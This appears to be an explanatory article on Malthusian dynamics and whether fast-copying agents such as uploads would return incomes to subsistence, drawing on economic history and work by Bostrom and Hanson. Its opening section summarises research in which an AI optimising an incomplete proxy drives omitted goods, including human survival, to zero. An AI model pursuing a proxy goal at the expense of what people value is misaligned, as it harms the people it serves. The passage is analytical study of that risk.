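# Does competition return surplus to subsistence when agents replicate quickly?

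## The argument and its terms

Economic growth can leave people, firms and other agents with a surplus, meaning more than they need to keep going. Some economists, evolutionary theorists and writers on future technology argue that this surplus is temporary wherever agents can multiply. They reason that agents that use their surplus to make more agents like themselves come to outnumber those that spend it on anything else, and the growing population divides the gains until each member has just enough to maintain and replace itself. Thomas Malthus made the best-known version of this argument, about human populations, in 1798. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson have since extended it to minds that run on computers and could copy themselves at will.

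The argument bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers worry that a powerful system with an incomplete list of goals will sacrifice whatever the list omits. A hopeful reply is that growth can supply more of everything, so nobody has to give anything up. If the argument about surplus is correct, this abundance will not last.

### Growth and the goods a goal leaves out

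Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized this worry in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values every attribute of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A machine maximizes a proxy goal that counts only some of these attributes. They proved that if this optimization brings the world to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that counts, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

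Their example is a content recommendation service whose designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives 5 of each, or 20 in all. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the machine ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, or 14.1 in all. If resources then grow so that the limit is 10,000, the same machine delivers about 71 each of revenue and engagement. The total is about seven times what the even split gave before growth, but diversity and well-being are still at zero.

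Growth in this example compensates for the loss but does not prevent it, so it helps little if nothing can compensate. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model the same mechanism in an economy that keeps growing. An AI in charge of everything maximizes one component of consumption and ignores another, which might be fresh water or breathable air. The ignored component uses resources and adds nothing to the AI's objective, so the AI sets it to its minimum, typically zero, and people die out while the economy is still growing.

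Where the omitted good is less vital, the outcome depends on the starting point. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers two goods, x and y, with the constraint that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Value is x + y, but the proxy counts only x, so optimization ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. Someone who starts with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25, while someone who starts with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25. Neth's condition for harm is that the present world contains some omitted good whose complete loss would outweigh any attainable gain elsewhere. Growth makes that condition harder to meet, because a larger budget allows larger gains elsewhere. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is more pessimistic about very capable agents. It finds that unless the goal's description carries an astronomical amount of information, an agent that maximizes it well enough brings about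 catastrophe. Limits on the agent's capabilities can make even a crude goal useful.

The hopeful reply is stronger when several parties hold resources and each looks after what it cares about. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, imagines two parties who share a fixed stock equally, so that one can gain only what the other loses. If the stock grows a thousandfold, a party left with only a tenth of the new total still has 200 times what it had before. The difference between half and nine-tenths then looks small beside the gain available to both, and they could lose all of that gain by fighting. Drexler concedes that this result does not follow from the standard logarithmic measure of utility, which assigns the same value to every doubling of wealth. The case depends on how people see the choice from their current position, and on their facing it as one large step. Drexler also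 concedes that some people want status or power over others, which growth cannot give to everyone.

This reply takes the number of claimants as given. But if a population doubles ten times, a thousandfold increase in resources leaves each member with about as much as before. How long ten doublings take depends on the kind of agent. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) suggested that the number of uploads, which are working computer emulations of particular human brains, might double in days or less.

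Goods can be neglected even if nobody writes down a goal that omits them. A commenter on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* observed that firms, governments and people pursue a mixture of objectives, and that those pursuing easily measured ones do better and so control a growing share of resources. Among agents that replicate, the number of copies serves as the proxy.

### Terms

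*Subsistence* is the income at which an agent can just maintain and replace itself. For a farm household, this is the grain needed to feed the parents and the children who will succeed them, and for an upload, it is the cost of running it. *Surplus* is income or resources above subsistence, such as a second ton of grain when a household needs only one. *Slack* is the freedom to spend surplus on things that do not help an agent survive or replicate. A household has slack if it can give its second ton to a feast without increasing its risk of losing the farm, but not if it must spend that ton on guards to stop its neighbours from seizing the land.

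A *replicator* is anything that copies itself, or that others copy, and that passes its traits to the copies. Bacteria and computer programs are examples. A *fixed factor* is an input whose supply cannot grow with the population that uses it, such as the land in a valley.

*Selection* is the change in a population that occurs because agents with some inherited traits multiply faster than others, and *fitness* is the rate at which a type multiplies in a given environment. Spiegelman's monster, which *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) uses as a warning, illustrates both. It was a strand of RNA, the molecule in which some viruses store their genes, that lost the parts it did not need in a test tube. It had higher fitness there than the original strands, so it replaced them through selection. For agents that live in societies, the environment includes laws and customs. Bostrom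 notes that a tax or a subsidy can change which types multiply.

### The premises

The argument has six premises:

1. Some agents have a surplus.
2. Some of these agents turn it into more agents like themselves, while others spend it on something else.
3. The new agents inherit the disposition to do the same.
4. Replication can outpace growth in output.
5. The agents need something scarce, whose supply does not keep up with their numbers.
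6. Nothing limits replication except the resources it requires.

The spread of farming fits most of this pattern. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes it as a change that competition forced on people without anyone choosing it. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so their groups were larger and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they displaced.

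Premise 4 concerns rates, so greater initial wealth delays the return to subsistence only briefly. Suppose each agent starts with 100 times its subsistence income, output grows by a very fast 10 per cent a year, and the population doubles every year. Income per agent then falls by 45 per cent a year and reaches subsistence in under eight years. Starting with 1,000 times subsistence income would delay this by about four years.

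### Two conclusions

People conclude from these premises that income per agent falls to subsistence and that traits which do not aid replication disappear. They often draw these conclusions together, but either can be true without the other.

In a hypothetical valley, the land yields enough grain for 100 households at subsistence. Ten households settle there, and every household with grain to spare raises extra children who start new households. Half the families sing in the evenings. Singing uses no grain, so singers and non-singers multiply equally fast. When the valley fills up, everyone is at subsistence and half the families still sing. Selection removes a useless trait only if the trait makes its bearers replicate more slowly.

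Now suppose a council allows only 50 households in the valley, so that each has twice what it needs. Some families spend the extra grain on feasts and often leave no heir. Others use it to raise several children, who inherit their parents' habits. When a household dies out, the council gives its land to one of these spare heirs. After enough generations the feasting families are gone, though every household is still rich.

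The fall in income therefore depends mainly on premises 4, 5 and 6, and the loss of traits mainly on premises 2 and 3. A cap on the number of agents prevents poverty, but selection still affects which agents fill the places.

"Disappear" is ambiguous. Bostrom distinguishes a type that dies out because its competitors obtain its resources from a type that survives, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a steadily shrinking fraction of the population. A type's fraction can shrink even when there is great abundance. Suppose one group doubles every generation, an equally large group only replaces itself, and output triples every generation. After ten generations the static group has gone from half the population to less than a tenth of one per cent, while average income has risen more than a hundredfold. Growth has preserved the amount of whatever that group values, but not its share. Bostrom regards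 even this outcome as a disaster, because the fast multipliers take up resources that could have served better purposes. But he allows that such agents could be a net benefit if they enlarge the total available to everyone else.

### Three fates of a surplus

*Dissipation* is the fall of surplus per agent toward zero through competition. The phrase suggests waste, and often there is none.

A surplus may be divided among more agents. When the valley goes from 50 households to 100, the harvest stays the same size and people still eat all of it. No household now has more than it needs to subsist, but 50 more households exist. Whether that is a bad exchange depends on the value of those lives.

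Competition may instead pass the surplus to someone else. When two bakers undercut each other, they give up their profits and their customers keep the money. If many millers want the only good site on a river, they bid against each other until the landowner collects nearly everything the site earns beyond a miller's costs. This is *rent*, payment to the owner of something scarce beyond what is needed to keep it in use. The millers are left at subsistence while the landowner gets rich, so someone who looked only at the millers would conclude that the surplus had vanished.

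Rivalry, by contrast, can use up a surplus. Carlsmith (2025), in a talk on whether goodness can compete, gives the example of an arms race, in which both sides build large arsenals though both would rather keep small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Bostrom adds casualties, collateral damage and lost chances to work together to the cost of the weapons. The essayist Scott Alexander had such races in mind when he wrote about "Moloch". Every party would prefer to avoid the waste, so an agreement that they can trust would help them all. Carlsmith warns against confusing this problem with competition that favours agents with worse values, where the winners have no reason to sign such an agreement.

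### The disputed premises

Few people deny that some agents now have a surplus, or that land and energy are scarce. Most of the disagreement is about premises 3, 4 and 6.

Over the last two centuries, human output has grown faster than population, which counts against premise 4 for humans. Bostrom attributes this to people wanting fewer children than they could support and to children taking about 15 years to mature. Software can be copied without that delay. On family size, Hanson (2009), in *This is the Dream Time*, points to groups such as the Hutterites that grow much faster than the societies around them. Their growth is evidence that preferences vary, but it supports a long-run forecast only if the children keep their parents' preferences and stay in the group, which is premise 3.

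Digital minds could make inheritance far more exact. Assadi argues that a civilization run by AI systems with constant goals could prevent its own values from drifting, because such systems need not die and people could reset any that strayed. New dispositions to multiply would then be unlikely to arise. But exact copying would also preserve any such disposition that existed at the start, and Bostrom thinks it is safe to assume that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could.

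The sharpest disagreement is over premise 6. Hanson expects incomes near subsistence "unless strong central controls prevent it". One reader replied that free reproduction is unlikely, because whoever is in charge will restrict it wherever it starts to cause trouble. On that view, some regions end up crowded and poor while others stay comfortable. Bostrom doubts that the comfortable regions could last, since a power that restrains its own growth falls behind rivals that do not. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could maintain the restraint. Assadi suggests that binding agreements among many powers could also do so, or that defences could be strong enough for a small, slow-growing community to ignore its neighbours.

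The thousandfold growth Drexler describes might make such agreements easier to reach, because parties who all expect to become rich have less reason to fight over shares. But they would have to agree on limits to copying early, before the new wealth supported a large population with an interest in rejecting those limits.

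## Population growth and income in the Malthusian model

In 1798 Thomas Malthus, an English curate and one of the first economists, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* to answer William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who believed that society could improve without limit. The essay assumes that people need food and will go on having children. An unchecked population keeps doubling, and Malthus took the doubling time of 25 years from the United States. The food supply of a settled country cannot keep doubling. Malthus thought it generous to suppose that every 25 years the country could add as much food as it had produced at the start. On those figures, after 225 years the population would be 512 times as large and the food supply only ten times as large.

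Population cannot keep growing faster than the food supply, so something must slow it down. Malthus described preventive checks, such as late marriage, which lower the birth rate, and positive checks, such as disease, war and extreme poverty, which raise the death rate. In his example, a country grows enough food to support seven million people comfortably, but its population then rises to eight million, so each person gets less to eat. More labourers look for work, so wages fall while the price of food rises. Couples put off marriage and struggle to raise children until the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to clear and manure more land. Food becomes plentiful again, and population growth resumes.

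### The model

Economists now express this argument in two equations. One gives income per head, y:

y = A(T/L)^a

Here T is the amount of land, L is the population, and A is the level of technology, meaning anything that raises the output of the same land and labour. The exponent a, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much production depends on land. In a competitive market, it is also the share of output that goes to landowners. If a is 0.5 and the population doubles, total output rises by 41 per cent but income per head falls by 29 per cent.

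Income per head falls as population grows because each extra worker on the same land adds less. The economic historian Gregory Clark illustrates this in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a draft chapter of *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), with a farmer who has fifty acres. Working alone, the farmer does best to let cattle or sheep fend for themselves. A second worker makes it possible to keep milk cows, several more could grow grain, and a larger group still could tend the land as a garden. At each step, food per acre rises but food per worker falls. England in 1800 had nearly twenty acres for every farm worker, while in coastal China and Japan one acre could support a family.

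The other equation gives the growth rate of the population, n:

n = c·ln(y/s)

Here s is subsistence income, and c measures how strongly population growth responds to income. If c is 0.01, a population with twice its subsistence income grows by about 0.7 per cent a year, one at subsistence stays the same size, and one at half subsistence shrinks by about 0.7 per cent a year. Researchers who study real populations usually split c into two coefficients. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, which covers Germany between 1730 and 1870, sets out the standard form. One coefficient measures how much the birth rate rises when wages rise (the preventive check), and the other measures how much the death rate falls. Their sum corresponds to c.

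Let x stand for ln(y/s), the gap between income and subsistence on a logarithmic scale. If technology improves at rate g and the amount of land is constant, income per head grows at g minus a times the growth of population. Since population grows at c·x, this means that

rate of change of x = g − a·c·x

If technology improves once and then stops, g is zero and x shrinks at the rate a·c, halving every ln2/(a·c) years. With a = 0.5 and c = 0.01, the half-life is 0.693/0.005, or about 139 years. An invention that doubles output would at first give people twice their subsistence income. They would be 41 per cent above subsistence after 139 years and 19 per cent above after 277. By the time income is back where it started, the population is four times as large.

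If technology keeps improving, x settles where the two terms balance, at g/(a·c). Growth of 0.1 per cent a year gives x = 0.2, which means an income about 22 per cent above subsistence. This surplus lasts as long as technology keeps improving, but it does not grow, because the population grows by 0.2 per cent a year and offsets each improvement. Income therefore returns fully to subsistence only if technology stands still.

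Human biology limits population growth to some maximum rate m, which the model has so far left out. Once the population is growing at m, more income cannot speed it up, and income per head grows at g − a·m, so it rises without limit if g is greater than a·m. Malthus's doubling time of 25 years corresponds to growth of about 2.8 per cent a year. If that is the maximum and a is 0.5, technology must improve by more than 1.4 per cent a year for income to keep rising. With slower progress, income settles below 16 times subsistence, the level at which population growth reaches its maximum when c is 0.01. For anything that can copy itself faster than people have children, the required rate of progress is proportionally higher.

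Escape also becomes easier as a falls. When a is zero, production needs no fixed factor and the income equation reduces to y = A. Each additional person then adds as much output as the existing average, so population growth doesn't lower income per person, and any steady growth in A raises it permanently.

### Landowners

Income per head is an average, and part of a population can keep a surplus while most people are at subsistence. Clark points out that the classical economists reasoned about the wages of unskilled workers, whereas income per head also includes rent and the return on capital. In 1817 David Ricardo argued that wages must always return to subsistence, later known as the iron law of wages, but he made no such claim about rents.

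Suppose that a is 0.5 and that 100 labourers produce 200 tons of grain on land that belongs to a few families. The labourers earn a ton each, which is subsistence, and the landowners receive the other 100 tons. A new plough then doubles output. At first each labourer earns two tons and the landowners get 200. The labourers raise more children, and their number grows to 400. The harvest is now 800 tons. Each labourer is back to one ton, but the landowners collect 400 tons from the same fields, four times what they had before the plough.

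The landowners have received all the lasting gain in income per person, and they keep it only as long as they don't multiply as the labourers did. A family stays rich if it leaves its estate to a single heir, but if it divides the estate among all its children in every generation, each heir's share of the rent keeps shrinking.

### Technology and population before 1500

Many economic historians still believe that most people before the Industrial Revolution lived in something like this model. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, the outline for a graduate course at Berkeley, describes the period from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE as one in which better technology led to more people rather than better lives. Clark supports this view with a calculation about family size. World population rose from perhaps 100,000 in 130,000 BCE to 770 million in 1800, which implies an average of only 2.005 surviving children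 per woman, though women can give birth to twelve or more. Some force must have kept populations close to replacement for a very long time. The calculation does not establish that this force was poverty, since epidemics and wars unrelated to income could also have kept numbers down.

The model also predicts that societies with better technology or better land will have denser populations but will not be richer. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. Their main difficulty was that population may also affect technology, so a simple correlation between the two would not show which caused which. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* credits the economist Ester Boserup with establishing that larger populations advance technology.

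Ashraf and Galor therefore measured technology by a much older event, using the date when most people in the territory of each modern country took up farming. The descendants of early farmers still had more advanced communications, industry and transport thousands of years later. Some unmeasured trait might have caused both early farming and dense settlement, so Ashraf and Galor also predicted the date of farming from the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species in each region. This method assumes that those species affected later populations only by changing when farming began.

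Across 147 countries in 1500, population density was 1.09 per cent higher where the history of farming was 1 per cent longer, after adjustment for latitude, access to water, land quality and continent. The difference rose to 2.08 per cent when Ashraf and Galor used wild species to predict when farming began, in the 96 countries with suitable data. With either method, density was about 0.6 per cent higher where land was 1 per cent more productive.

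Ashraf and Galor had income estimates for only 31 countries in 1500. Among these countries, a 1 per cent longer farming history was associated with 1.34 per cent more people per square kilometre but only 0.16 per cent more income per head. Land that was 1 per cent more productive was associated with 0.58 per cent more people per square kilometre and 0.04 per cent more income per head. Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the same was true for the years 1 and 1000. Ashraf and Galor also looked at changes within countries, to rule out permanent national differences as the explanation. Where technology had advanced more between 1000 BCE and 1 CE, population density changed significantly over the following thousand years, while income barely changed.

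The evidence on density is stronger than the evidence on income. With 31 countries, the margin of error around the 0.16 estimate extends to roughly 0.4, so a moderate effect on living standards is still possible. The income estimates come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who had little data for most of the period. Ashraf and Galor considered whether Maddison had filled the gaps by assuming a Malthusian world, which would make their test circular. Maddison denied it, and they report that their results hold up under checks for this problem. Clark suspects the opposite, that Maddison assumed better technology made people richer. If so, the errors would bias the results against Ashraf and Galor's finding.

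### England and the Black Death

Comparing countries gives little idea of how long a population takes to adjust. Researchers study this in England, where records of wages and population go back to the thirteenth century. The Black Death, which arrived there in 1348, was almost like an experiment because it killed people without destroying land, buildings or knowledge. In the model, such an event should raise the survivors' incomes, and incomes should then fall back as the population recovers.

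*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that the Black Death reduced England's population by 32 per cent. Landlords resisted the rise in wages that followed, and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages at their level before the plague. The cap may have had some effect in the 1350s, but wages rose strongly in the 1360s. Serfdom collapsed as landlords competed for scarce workers. Further outbreaks kept the population low, and by 1450 England had about half as many people as in 1300. Between 1270 and 1440 the real daily wage of unskilled building workers rose by 161 per cent. Workers took some of this gain as leisure. One set of estimates suggests that people worked fewer days after the plague, in which case yearly income rose by about 70 per cent.

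After 1450 the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that technology had hardly changed between those dates, because any lasting improvement would have allowed the same number of people to earn more. They estimate that productivity growth in England was zero before 1600.

Even the low wages of this period were well above starvation level. According to Clark, a farm labourer earned the equivalent of about nine pounds of wheat a day in 1650 and eighteen in 1400. Two pounds would have kept a labourer alive and fit for work. Clark still describes both years as times of subsistence, because the population was stable. Subsistence in this sense depends on customs and disease as well as calories. Frequent plague raises it, because people must be better off for births to make up for the extra deaths. Late marriage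 also raises it. Better sanitation lowers it, which eventually makes the population larger, longer-lived and poorer.

If any income at which a population is stable counts as subsistence, then no wage, however high, can refute the claim that people were living at subsistence. *The Malthusian Trap*, an introduction to the subject, makes the related point that "Malthusian" refers to a relationship between population and income, not to a standard of living. The claim that population responds to income strongly enough to return income to the level at which population is stable can still be wrong.

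### How strong was the feedback?

In England, measured population growth responded only weakly to income. In Bouscasse and colleagues' main estimate, doubling real income raised population growth by about 2 percentage points per decade, and the range of plausible values included zero. When they allowed for changes in days worked, the response was about 6 percentage points per decade, and the range excluded zero. These estimates correspond to values of c of about 0.003 and 0.009. The half-life of a shock to population or wages before the Industrial Revolution was 356 years on the main estimate and 115 years on the other.

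Earlier estimates for England vary just as widely. Bouscasse and colleagues cite one study that found a half-life of 107 years and another that found 431. Arnaud Deseau calibrated a model to English data in *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World* and got 112 years. Lewis's *Out of Subsistence* (2024) summarizes a later version of Deseau's paper, which compared nine European economies between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries and found that the strength of the trap differed significantly among them.

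All of these are much slower than the simplest versions of the theory imply. In Ashraf and Galor's model, parents spend a fixed fraction of their income on children, so doubling income doubles the number of surviving children. When a is 0.5, the gap between income and subsistence then halves in one generation. In the English data, doubling income would raise the population by no more than about a fifth over thirty years.

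Sceptics conclude that population growth cannot have held incomes down. Their evidence, described in VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously*, includes studies of pre-industrial Europe, which have often found that income affected population growth too weakly to stop wages from rising when technology improved. They also point to long periods of prosperity, some lasting centuries, in ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic world and the Dutch Republic. But Madsen, Robertson and Ye (2019), in *Malthus was right*, argued that earlier work had not identified the relationship properly. They assembled new population data for up to 17 countries, starting in 900 CE, and found support for the Malthusian explanation of stagnant wages. Errors in old wage records could account for part of the disagreement, because random errors in measured income make its effect on population growth look weaker than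 it was.

Even a weak response can hold income down if technology improves slowly enough, because the lasting gap depends on the ratio of g to a·c. World population figures suggest that productivity grew by about 0.04 per cent a year between 1200 and 1500. The table shows where income would settle at that rate and at two faster ones, with a = 0.5.

| Growth of technology per year | Income if c = 0.01 | Income if c = 0.003 |
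|---|---|---|
| 0.04 per cent | 8 per cent above subsistence | 31 per cent above subsistence |
| 0.1 per cent | 22 per cent above subsistence | 95 per cent above subsistence |
| 0.5 per cent | 2.7 times subsistence | 28 times subsistence |

At medieval rates of progress, the disputed strength of the feedback makes only a modest difference to the level at which income settles, but it matters much more at modern rates. A weak feedback also explains how a Malthusian economy could have had golden ages. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of 3 per cent per decade would eventually have doubled the English wage, and that 6 per cent would have quadrupled it. If progress then stopped, wages would take several centuries to fall back, so someone born in the middle of such a period would have had no reason to think it temporary.

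The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris objects to the idea that living standards barely changed before 1800. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), he estimates that the energy people captured per head rose through most of the last sixteen thousand years, with long interruptions such as the one between 100 and 600 CE. Houses from about 1500 CE were far better than those of four to six thousand years earlier, and he estimates that prosperity in manufactured goods had roughly tripled. Yet skeletons suggest that diet and health were typically no better in 1500 CE than in 4000 BCE.

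Morris notes that Malthus expected something like this. In a passage that later writers mostly ignore, Malthus distinguished food from "wrought commodities", whose raw materials are plentiful and whose supply can therefore grow with demand. The model can accommodate this distinction if births and deaths depend mainly on food, because population growth then returns only food per head to a fixed level. Better pots and sturdier houses can accumulate as long as they take little land from food and do not lead to larger families. Morris's evidence therefore counts more against the claim that living standards stayed flat than against the feedback from food to population. Even so, a tripling over some 5,500 years is growth of only about 0.02 per cent a year.

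### The escape after 1800

Malthus and Ricardo wrote just before their theory stopped describing England, where the population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. The early part of this growth fit their theory, since real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 while productivity rose substantially. Friedrich Engels blamed employers for keeping the gains, and economists now call the stagnation of wages in early industrial England "Engels' Pause". Bouscasse and colleagues offer the Malthusian explanation that rapid growth of the workforce held wages down. When they took wages and days worked as given, their estimate of how population responds to income reproduced most of the population growth after 1740. This supports the view that income did affect population growth, even if weakly.

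Sustained wage growth began only in the 1820s, and explanations differ over which part of the model changed. One group of explanations concerns technology. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of productivity growth to about 1600 and estimate it at 2 per cent per decade until 1800 and 5 per cent per decade from 1810. If this date is right, growth began too early to have been caused by the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which secured Parliament's power and which some economists credit with making property safe enough for investment. Printing, the spread of literacy, the Reformation and the growth of overseas trade fit the timing better. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that growth continued because wages in eighteenth-century England were high and coal was cheap, which made it profitable to invent machines that used coal and saved labour.

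Coal also made land less important. Before steam power, most energy came from firewood and the muscles of people and animals, all of which needed land. Coal supplied about 7 of the 65 petajoules of energy that England and Wales used in 1560, and 1,689 of the 1,835 they used in 1850. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the exponent on land, a, fell by roughly half between 1760 and 1860, from 0.54 to 0.29. They infer this partly from rents, which rose only modestly while labour and capital grew very fast. Imported food would also have held English rents down, so part of the estimated fall in a may reflect the use of other countries' land.

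This change was powerful because a weaker dependence on land lets wages rise while the population grows. In the estimates that allow for days worked, a fell from 0.49 to 0.22. With productivity growth of 6 per cent per decade, wages would eventually have reached four times their no-growth level at the old value of a and eighteen times at the new one, even if people had never begun to have smaller families. With a at 0.22 and population growing at Malthus's maximum of 2.8 per cent a year, technology has to improve by about 0.6 per cent a year to meet the escape condition, which is roughly what England achieved. The population was growing by only about 1 per cent a year, so wages could rise.

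Other accounts emphasize new land. Clark attributes much of the early rise in wages to cheap foreign food and raw materials, and to lower taxes after Napoleon's defeat. High fertility in much of Europe had also created a surplus of workers who could find better opportunities in the Americas. Blanc and Wacziarg (2025) argue in *Malthusian Migrations* that these workers' departure relieved population pressure at home and sped up the transition to modern growth. In the model, emigration reduces L, and imports have much the same effect as an increase in T. Either would give only temporary relief if population kept responding to income as before.

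The remaining change was in how population growth responded to income. *From Stagnation to Growth* (Galor 2004) surveys theories that try to explain both the long stagnation and the escape from it with a single mechanism. At first, more people produce more new ideas, and better technology supports more people. Progress eventually gets fast enough to make education worthwhile, because skills help workers cope with new methods. Parents then have fewer children and spend more on each. Slower population growth leaves more of the gains from technology as income per head. These theories explain the fall in fertility as a result of growth. The timing in England suggests that this fall did not start the rise in wages, which was under way decades before richer people began to have fewer children.

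Bouscasse and colleagues date that reversal to the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They suggest that the rising value of education and women's greater bargaining power within marriage contributed to it. Once higher income reduces births by more than it reduces deaths, c is negative. Population then grows more slowly as people get richer, which raises their income further for as long as fertility stays low.

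## Why present affluence might be an exception

The fall in family size among richer people is part of what demographers call the *demographic transition*, in which death rates and then birth rates fall as a country develops. If the fall in birth rates is permanent, human populations can keep their surplus. In *This is the Dream Time*, Robin Hanson argues that it belongs to a brief and unusual era. He predicts that our descendants will remember the present as a time when people were rich enough to act on beliefs and values that did not help them survive or reproduce.

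### The limit to growth

Income per head rises only while output grows faster than population, so Hanson asks how long output could keep growing. If it doubled just once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, but our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. After some 23,000 years, output would pass 10^70 times its present level, and each atom would have to yield as much as the whole world economy does today. Settling other galaxies would not remove the limit. Bostrom points out that even if people spread in all directions at the speed of light, their resources would grow only as a power of time, while an unchecked population grows exponentially.

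If output reached a limit, everyone could stay rich as long as population stopped growing too. Hanson's argument therefore requires some part of the population to keep growing, and besides the Hutterites he names the Hmong and the Mormons as examples.

Such a group can start very small. Suppose it has 100,000 members, its women have six children each, all the children survive, and four-fifths of them stay in the group. Membership then multiplies by 2.4 every generation and passes eight billion in thirteen generations, or a little under 400 years. The conclusion depends on these rates staying the same for all thirteen generations.

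### Income and adaptive behaviour

Hanson spends most of the essay on behaviour. He argues that wealth protects people from their mistakes, so they can live long and happily while acting on beliefs that would have ruined their ancestors. He also thinks that people evolved to spend more on allies and reputation in good times, because few other investments lasted until bad times came. Now that good times have lasted so long, this tendency leads people to spend heavily on leisure, medicine, charity and politics. Professional storytellers and advertisers also influence them far more than anyone in a small band of hunters could have. The results Hanson lists are small families, medicine that does not improve health and education that does not make people more productive.

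This claim is separate from the claim about income. A population that multiplied as fast as biology allows would be behaving adaptively, and it would still get richer if technology improved fast enough to meet the escape condition. The singing households in the full valley were poor but still kept a useless custom. Hanson's word "delusion" covers both false beliefs and values that do not aid reproduction. A couple who stop at two children because they want time for other pursuits need not hold any false beliefs.

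Hanson is probably right about family size, because having fewer children does seem to mean having fewer descendants. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites a study that found a nearly linear relationship between how many children people had and how many grandchildren. This is evidence against the idea that small families are adaptive because parents can spend more on each child, and those children might then have larger families of their own. Hanson's essay offers no data on medicine or education.

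Bostrom had made a similar argument in 2004, though he did not claim that people were deluded. People who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and for raising children, which was enough to produce descendants before reliable contraception. Bostrom calls the present mismatch an "evolutionary disequilibrium". He expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control, unless a culture that prized large families spread first.

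Bostrom cites a twin study in which Catholic women had about 20 per cent more reproductive success than women of other religions. University-educated women had 35 per cent less than those with under seven years of schooling. Selection requires differences like these, but they change later generations only if children inherit them. Bostrom's forecast also assumes that the environment stays stable long enough for selection to adapt people to it.

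### Cultural drift

Shortly before the essay's fifteenth anniversary in 2024, Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he had let the issue of delusions distract him. He had noticed that the world had fewer distinct cultures and that selection among them had weakened, but had missed that cultures were also changing faster from within. He also had not thought much about how hard and painful it might be to strengthen selection again.

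In Robin Hanson's newer theory, which he calls cultural drift, selection acts on whole cultures. A community enforces some norms, such as those about marriage, so strongly that individuals cannot try out alternatives. Selection can improve these norms only if communities with different norms differ in how well they do. In an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says such selection works best when there are many cultures, harmful norms have severe consequences, circumstances change slowly and cultures rarely change at random.

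Hanson thinks the world of 1700 met these conditions. Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities, each of about a thousand people, lived near the edge of survival and tried to do things as their parents had. Communities that adopted harmful customs shrank, and their neighbours absorbed them. Governments later merged these communities into one or two hundred national cultures, and over the last century the world's elites have largely merged into one. Wealth and peace now protect cultures from the effects of bad norms. The world economy once doubled about every thousand years and now doubles about every 20, so norms have much less time to adapt.

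Hanson regards falling fertility as one result. Overcoming Bias' *Our Eight Great Contests* predicts that our civilization will probably fall and that others with quite different values will replace it. He expects that AI able to do most human jobs would have the same cultural problem. Overcoming Bias' *Staying Like Foragers* suggests that the successors might descend from the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews). In October 2026 Hanson added that civilizations may fall and rise indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

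In the 2009 essay, Hanson expected population to outgrow the economy and a long, stable era to follow. He now expects population to fall first, and innovation to stop as it does. In the Malthusian model, fewer people on the same land have more income each, so drift alone does not return anyone to subsistence. For that, the successors would have to multiply until they had used up the spare land.

The evidence for cultural drift is thin. Hanson asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and to classify each as a move toward hunter-gatherer or farmer habits. Of the changes they could classify, the models put 89 per cent of those since 1926 in the hunter-gatherer group, compared with 37 per cent of those between 1400 and 1726. But the same models chose and classified the changes, and a hunter-gatherer habit is not necessarily maladaptive today.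 One reader of *Our Eight Great Contests* also denied that a single world culture exists, citing reviving nationalism and the rivalry between Western republics, militant Islam and the Chinese Communist Party.

Fertility is falling in very different countries at once, which could mean that they share a culture or that they share economic conditions. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, emphasize changing norms about work, parenting and leisure, and more alternatives to raising children. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, blames modernity for making childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive.

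### Do children inherit their parents' family size?

Whichever explanation is right, low fertility will not last if people who want large families pass that wish on. Collins and Page built a population forecast on this idea, using *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait that is due to genetic differences. Most estimates of the heritability of how many children people have in modern societies are between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danish twins, it was close to zero before the demographic transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. One explanation is that contraception and new ways of life gave people more choice, so inherited differences in what they wanted began to affect how many children they had.

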